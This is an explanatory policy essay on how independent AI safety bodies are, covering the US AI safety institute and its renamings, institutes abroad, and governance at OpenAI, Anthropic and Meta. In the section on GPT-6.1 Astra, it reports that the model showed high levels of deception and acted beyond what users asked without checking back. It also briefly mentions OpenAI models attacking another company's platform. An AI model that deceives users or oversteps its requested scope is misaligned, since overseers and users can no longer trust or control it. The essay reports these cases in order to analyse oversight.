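The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

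*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency's emphasis shifted from safety to standards and innovation when it was first renamed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. He also asked it to guard against foreign regulation that he considered a needless burden on American technology. This second task gives CAISI a reason to play down dangers in American models, because foreign regulators could cite its findings.

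The government has also told CAISI what to look for, asking it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat the party's claims. The results may well be right, and a government has good reasons to study a rival's technology. But these were the results the administration wanted, so they show little about whether CAISI could publish unwelcome ones.

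By August 2026 the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and Congress had begun to ask why. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was ordered to stop, its staff were being cautious, or it had too few people to finish the work. Whatever the reason, the public went without the reports until at least November.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the institute and fired him within days, and ABC News gives no reason. A successor therefore cannot know what would lead to another dismissal, and is more likely to do what the government wants without being asked than if a reason had been given.

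The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. His departure is weaker evidence of political pressure. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a Commerce Department official's statement that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. In the meantime, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also ran the institute. Raman is a presidential appointee, and because he also has a much larger laboratory to run, he has less time than a full-time director to defend the institute's work.

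The budget makes this harder. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a pooled fund, a single developer's contribution would be at least as large as the institute's entire budget. A body this small can also lose much of its knowledge if a few people leave, and ABC News reports that some staff have left the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

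OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. It may sincerely want competent testing, but the request also fits a commercial interest, because a company facing different rules in New York, California and Illinois may prefer one federal tester that it can refuse. The institute relies on such companies for access to models. An executive order asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to. In September 2026 Trump asked leading developers to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing", without explaining how the government would check whether they did.

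The institute may also face competition from a new body. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). If the regulator took over the most important tests, the institute could remain open but have little to do.

### Does it help to be close to the president?

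Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, which suggests they thought the staff were at risk. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. ABC News calls the institute an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no public document seems to specify who may now give it instructions.

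People who favour the arrangement argue that a small unit deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. Officials who work closely with the president's staff may be able to warn them about a dangerous model within hours, and may also get more money. British experience supports part of this argument, since AISI has had a much larger budget and the attention of several prime ministers, and Burnham quoted its directors' warning to MPs the day after they sent it.

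The argument has two weaknesses. First, the British institute continued to publish while ministers gave it money and attention, so the public could see some of what they were paying for. The American institute has moved closer to the White House while publishing nothing. Second, the arrangement is informal, so the White House can ignore the institute again as soon as its findings become inconvenient, without revoking any order or explaining itself to Congress.

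There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a finding, but if it did, outsiders would be unable to compare the two versions. The new reporting arrangement does not easily explain why publication stopped, because Congress was already asking about that in August and the former officials described the request as recent in November.

A written agreement could keep most of the benefits. Under it, the institute would brief the president's staff on urgent dangers but keep control of its testing and published conclusions. The agreement would also specify who may ask for what. Congress could then at least ask whether both sides were following it.

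### Institutes in five other countries

Several other governments created institutes soon after Britain and the United States did. The table shows the legal form each institute had when it began, and one later change in South Korea.

| Country | Legal form | What it means for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (2024) | A unit of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry | The agency has a founding law, but a minister appoints its head and sets its goals |
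| South Korea (2024) | A unit of a state-funded electronics research institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute |
| Canada (2024) | A programme of the industry ministry, with research through a national laboratory and a non-profit body | Ministers control the programme, but outside researchers do part of the work |
| Singapore (2024) | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The university employs the staff, while the government provides the money |
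| India (2025) | A network of universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI programme | The electronics ministry coordinates the work and funds it |

South Korea comes closest to protecting its institute by statute, but a mention in a statute can make an institute look more independent than it is. The Korean law mainly permits the minister to operate an institute and lists what the institute should do. It does not forbid the minister from instructing the institute or protect the director from dismissal, and the minister could presumably stop operating the institute.

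Singapore and India rely on universities, which may give researchers a different kind of protection, because a minister cannot dismiss a professor over a finding and academics expect to publish. But the government can decline to renew a grant, and developers may be unwilling to share an unreleased model with a university network they consider insecure. Britain's institute gets deeper access partly because it belongs to the state.

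### Does a testing body need a regulator's protection?

A body that only tests AI models needs less protection than a regulator against some kinds of control, because its decisions don't bind companies and ministers can disagree with it. Ministers can reasonably set its broad subjects, since the public pays for the work and somebody has to set priorities between risks such as hacking and fraud. They should have less say over which models it tests, because they could otherwise shield the country's leading developer by directing the testers to other developers' models.

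On publication, however, an institute needs more protection than a regulator does. A regulator's decision to grant or refuse a licence becomes known, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. If an institute shelves a report, outsiders may not know that a test took place.

Ministers have one good reason to hold back part of a report. An account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist design one too. But the institute could publish the result and keep the method secret, as security researchers do when they describe a software flaw without publishing the code to exploit it. A few findings may be too dangerous to publish even in outline. A committee of legislators with security clearance could read those, so that ministers would not be the only people who knew what they had withheld.

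The next most important issue is access to models. An institute with no legal right to see a model relies on the government's favour to persuade developers to grant access, which they do partly because they want good relations with ministers. If the institute distanced itself from ministers, it could become more dependent on the companies. A government that wants to make its institute independent should therefore give it a legal right of access before loosening the ministry's control, or at the same time.

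The third priority is staff. An institute with mediocre staff has little to offer, because it can't refuse a licence as a regulator can. *Guardrails for growth* says that access to talent and voluntary cooperation have made AISI's work possible, and that the government should protect both. Pay helps attract researchers, but many also build their careers on published work, so a ban on publishing probably drives away the people an institute most needs. Those who stay may start to think about their next job at a developer.

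Protecting the director from dismissal also matters, mainly because a director who fears it may delay or soften a report. After *Slaughter*, the US Congress may be unable to give that protection to the director of a body within the executive branch. A law that fixed publication dates and let the testers sign their own results would still leave a president with less to gain from replacing the director. Britain's Parliament faces no such constitutional obstacle and could protect both the director and the reports.

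## Can a board inside an AI company restrain the company?

OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. But there is no public record of either body stopping a release that managers wanted. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive once, and he returned within five days.

### Who controls the directors?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, whoever holds most of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Directors then have about as little protection from a majority shareholder as FTC commissioners now have from the president.

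Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore delay a risky model if it thinks an accident would ruin the company. The board would find it harder to justify a delay that cost shareholders money and protected only people outside the company.

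Directors have more freedom in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written in its charter. Anthropic is one, and its charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

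This form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it hardly forces them to. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance the two. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue or, in a listed company, those who own at least $2 million worth if that is less. Judges accept almost any balance if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the charter gives that right to someone else.

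Nonprofits have no shareholders. Their directors usually choose their own successors and owe their duties to the organisation's mission. If they neglect it, the state's attorney general can take them to court.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in charge, and investors had no vote on the board's members. Few boards in the industry had stronger formal protection from investors.

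On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many owned stakes in the company and had expected to sell some at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

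No court had found the dismissal unlawful. The directors could have refused to back down, but they would have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff. OpenAI's board therefore had a great deal of formal independence but very little in practice once it used its most important power.

The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. They gave employees no concrete example of what Altman had concealed, so employees had little reason to risk their jobs and shares for the board. A law firm that later reviewed the affair concluded that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Employees might have been more willing to support a board that showed them test results from a dangerous model.

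### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the proposal because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After long negotiations, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control and completed a revised version of the restructuring in October 2025.

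The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The foundation holds special shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, agrees to sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's own board can decide to give up the special shares.

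On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual requirement that directors of public benefit corporations balance the two. But the memorandum does not define a safety issue. Releasing a model in October instead of December affects both safety and revenue, so directors who wanted the earlier date could call it a commercial decision.

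The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract between the foundation and the company was to secure this right. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives all the safety information that its directors get.

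The committee's weak point is the foundation's board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the foundation and the company had identical boards except for Kolter. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, said this undermined the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because the foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. OpenAI promised that a second foundation director would be off the company's board within a year, but those two would still be a minority of the foundation's board.

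Neither attorney general obtained a fixed term for Kolter or any other protection from removal for the committee's members. If the committee blocked an important model, the foundation's directors could replace its members with more agreeable ones. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

The attorneys general can make this riskier for OpenAI. California must get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in who controls the company or to a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's rights. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense, and can enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court. OpenAI must also tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority. But the memorandum does not require notice when the committee's members change, and a right to notice does not by itself let the state veto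 a change.

California also has an interest in OpenAI's success. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and has promised to keep its headquarters there. In the German data protection case, EU judges cited a government's interest in the regional economy as a reason to doubt its impartiality. An elected attorney general might hesitate to sue an employer that could move elsewhere.

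Critics disagreed about how much the states had achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal looks like such an attempt, although the way it ended supports Weissman's conclusion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but maintained that it went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

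### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start, so it had no charity to put in charge. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Class T shares that let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they can elect rose in stages as time passed and the company raised more money, and it is now a majority of the board.

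Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms. In October 2026 four of the five places were filled, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

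The trustees have successful careers elsewhere, so they do not depend on Anthropic for a living, but their power over it is indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's share prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. If OpenAI's committee thought that a model due for release next week was too dangerous, it could halt the release. Anthropic's trustees could advise the directors to stop it, but if the directors refused, the trustees would have to find replacements, who would then have to win a board vote and give orders to the chief executive.

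The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. Perhaps they saw no conflict coming, but if a dispute over a release had arisen suddenly, they would have entered it without a majority.

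The trust usually elects experienced executives, including Reed Hastings of Netflix and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic noted that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Someone with that background knows what it is like to wait for a regulator's permission, but also what a delay costs a company.

Anthropic's original design let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. As loops explains, the company's charter contained no such override, so the rule had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. It also had not published a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could choose. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many shareholders it would take to end the trust's power.

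### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
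| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Together, the trust and the founders can now elect every director. Even if an investment fund that wanted faster releases bought billions of dollars' worth of shares, it couldn't replace any director against their wishes. So the new structure protects the trust quite well from outside shareholders.

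It does much less to protect the trust from the founders, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees can win a serious dispute with the founders only if enough employees side with them, and many employees own shares.

The founders also have money at stake. Each has about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which should weaken the influence of money on their decisions, though each would still keep about $4 billion in shares. Giving shares away does not reduce their voting power, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares they own. It lapses only after the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If the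 founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

The listing also makes Anthropic easier to sue. A small group of shareholders with $2 million of stock between them, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can now bring a case claiming that the directors neglected the company's public purpose. Before the listing, they would have needed 2% of the company. They would still have to persuade a judge that no reasonable director could have struck the same balance, and shareholders who think the company is too cautious can bring the same kind of case.

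### A narrower board at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board shows what a company may accept from a body with carefully limited powers, though its work is not about AI safety. The board has reviewed decisions about users' posts since 2020. Under its charter, Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

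The trustees who manage the board's money may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This is a private version of for-cause removal. Neither OpenAI's undertakings nor Anthropic's public account of its trust contains a rule as clear.

In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and the company then limited it to two years. The board has much less influence over general policy. When Meta loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, the board criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the change.

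A ruling on one post costs Meta very little, which is probably why the company agreed to obey such rulings. A board that could stop a frontier model might delay billions of dollars in revenue, so a company has far more reason to resist its decisions.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely on their own senior staff for oversight. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind named internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review plans for dealing with dangerous models. Microsoft's framework from the same year left the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. Such councils can give good advice, but their members work for the people they might need to overrule.

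### How well protected are the three bodies?

The table rates how well each body is protected, on paper, from its company's managers and investors. "Strong" means that the managers and investors do not hold the power in question, "partial" that they share it or that a rule limits it, and "weak" that little stops them from using it. The ratings are rough because some of the companies' agreements are private.

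| Channel | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Weak: the foundation's board chooses the members, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board | Strong: trustees elect their successors | Partial: Meta chose the first co-chairs, and the board now helps to choose its members |
| Removal | Weak: no fixed term and no list of grounds | Partial: a trustee needs the other trustees' votes every year | Strong: no removal over a content decision |
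| Instructions | Partial: members may consider only the mission, but the foundation's board can change the committee's authority | Partial: managers cannot direct the trustees, but founders and employees can reportedly overrule them | Strong: Meta cannot change a ruling on a post |
| Budget | Partial: the company must give the foundation the resources it reasonably needs | Weak: the trust's share brings in no money to pay for its own experts | Partial: Meta cannot take money back but decides whether to add more |
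| Staff | Weak: the people who test models work for the company | Partial: trustees have other careers but rely on the company's staff to explain its models | Strong: the board has its own staff |
| Access to information | Partial: the chair sees what the company's directors see, but managers prepare it | Partial: the company must give advance notice of certain actions | Partial: Meta supplies the facts of a case and can decline to answer questions |
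| Publication | Weak: the company must report on its mission, but the committee need not publish its decisions | Weak: the trust does not have to make public filings | Strong: the board publishes its rulings and reasons |
| Abolition or restructuring | Partial: California must have notice of major changes and can go to court | Partial: changing the trust takes more than a decision by managers | Partial: the charter requires the board's consent to amendments, but Meta could stop funding it |

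Meta's board is the best protected of the three, but its decisions are the least important. Of the two AI bodies, the committee has more power over releases, while the trust's members are more independent. A company could combine these strengths by letting trustees who own no shares and choose new trustees themselves appoint a committee that can halt a release.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own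 researchers.

OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release, but not that a board can. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents the decision as the company's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows managers to make such a choice. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. There is no public sign that the leaders wanted to release the model and the committee stopped them.

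The committee may still have influenced OpenAI's managers. Managers who know that a committee can block a model may withdraw it before being asked, a form of prior compliance that benefits the public. OpenAI's managers also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want a deceptive model, and in July OpenAI's models had attacked another company's platform. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

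OpenAI could make such cases much easier to judge by publishing what the advisory group recommended and whether the committee voted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The committee could publish a shortened version of that explanation with its own decision, without revealing anything useful to criminals.

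A company can avoid a board's veto by launching a model without asking the board, as an earlier case shows. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. A committee's veto is harder to bypass if the company's systems block a model's launch until the committee has recorded its approval.

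Staff who think managers are ignoring them can resign in protest, but this also removes people who might have warned the board. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the year after the board's defeat. One was Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control highly capable AI. When he resigned in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The evaluators whom OpenAI let into its offices in November 2026 give the committee another source of information, but they cannot replace colleagues who work on the models every day.

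### Protecting safety staff like public officials

Caputo proposes giving a company's safety teams some of the protections that US agencies such as the Federal Reserve have had. He argues that a strong board is not enough if the people who inform it work for the chief executive. When he wrote in 2024, OpenAI's leaders appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, its membership changed every year, and no rule protected members from dismissal. If the testing team found a danger, the advisory group could disagree and recommend doing nothing.

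He would require the board to approve appointments to the testing team and the advisory group, protect their members from removal, and have them report directly to the board. A separate fund would pay them, so that opposing the chief executive would not threaten their income. Longer fixed terms would fit this plan, since he complains that yearly rotation prevents the group from building up experience.

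Anthropic could afford to fund a safety team permanently. If the team cost $200 million a year, a $5 billion fund earning 4% a year could pay for it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, so the fund would have taken about 4% of the proceeds. The fund would have to avoid the company's own shares, because a decision to hold back a model could otherwise reduce the team's budget.

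Removing shares from the staff's pay is harder. Employees who own company stock lose money when they delay a profitable model, but safety researchers who give up their stock may earn far less than the company's engineers. The company could instead offer them cash or shares in a broad investment fund. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what safety staff recommend.

A company is constitutionally free to protect its safety chief from dismissal, whereas after *Slaughter* Congress cannot give most regulators the same protection. But a promise in an employment contract is weaker than a statute, because the company can break it and pay compensation, and American courts rarely force an employer to take somebody back. The promise would be stronger if the charter allowed only the foundation's committee or the trust to dismiss the safety chief.

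Giving the head of safety job security could also lead a chief executive to choose someone more agreeable, as ministers seem to do when regulators are hard to dismiss. A board vote on the appointment prevents this only if the board is willing to reject the chief executive's candidate.

Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow a company down and divert money from useful products. He considers this acceptable because a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. But a safety team can also be wrong, and a company needs some way to correct it. The board could keep the right to overrule the team if it had to put its decision in writing and send it to the attorney general or an outside evaluator.

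### Investors, staff and suppliers

The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that unusual governance structures can restrain the profit motive, and Caputo thinks the fight at OpenAI supports him. On this view, a board's legal powers matter only while the people who supply the company's money, labour and computers accept them.

Anthropic's suppliers show how close these relationships can become. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments and, Zinner reports, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and remained ready to provide another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions were met. Google has influence even without votes, because a company that cannot run its models without a supplier has to care what that supplier thinks.

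Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to bring in $800 billion. The payments are spread over time and revenue has been growing quickly, but directors who halted a major model for a year would have to explain how the company would pay its bills. Anthropic could afford to wait some months for a safer model, though. It had about $131 billion in hand before its share offering, in which it sold 1.127 billion shares, including all the extra shares its banks had an option to buy (Anthropic 2026).

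It is harder to predict which side staff will take. At OpenAI, they defeated the board in 2023, but in 2026 their concerns helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. They are probably more likely to support a board that shows them evidence about a specific model than one that attacks a popular leader. A board that wants their help should therefore get to know the researchers and explain its reasons before a crisis. Employees with valuable shares might still side with management if a decision threatened the whole company.

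Competitors limit a board even if investors, staff and suppliers all support it. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research, and that it will not slow down alone. A trustee who believes this may conclude that stopping a model would only hand the market to a less careful developer. The trustee might be wrong, but no company's board can order a rival to wait. Only a government can make every developer follow the same rule, and Caputo himself says that some outside regulation would still be necessary.
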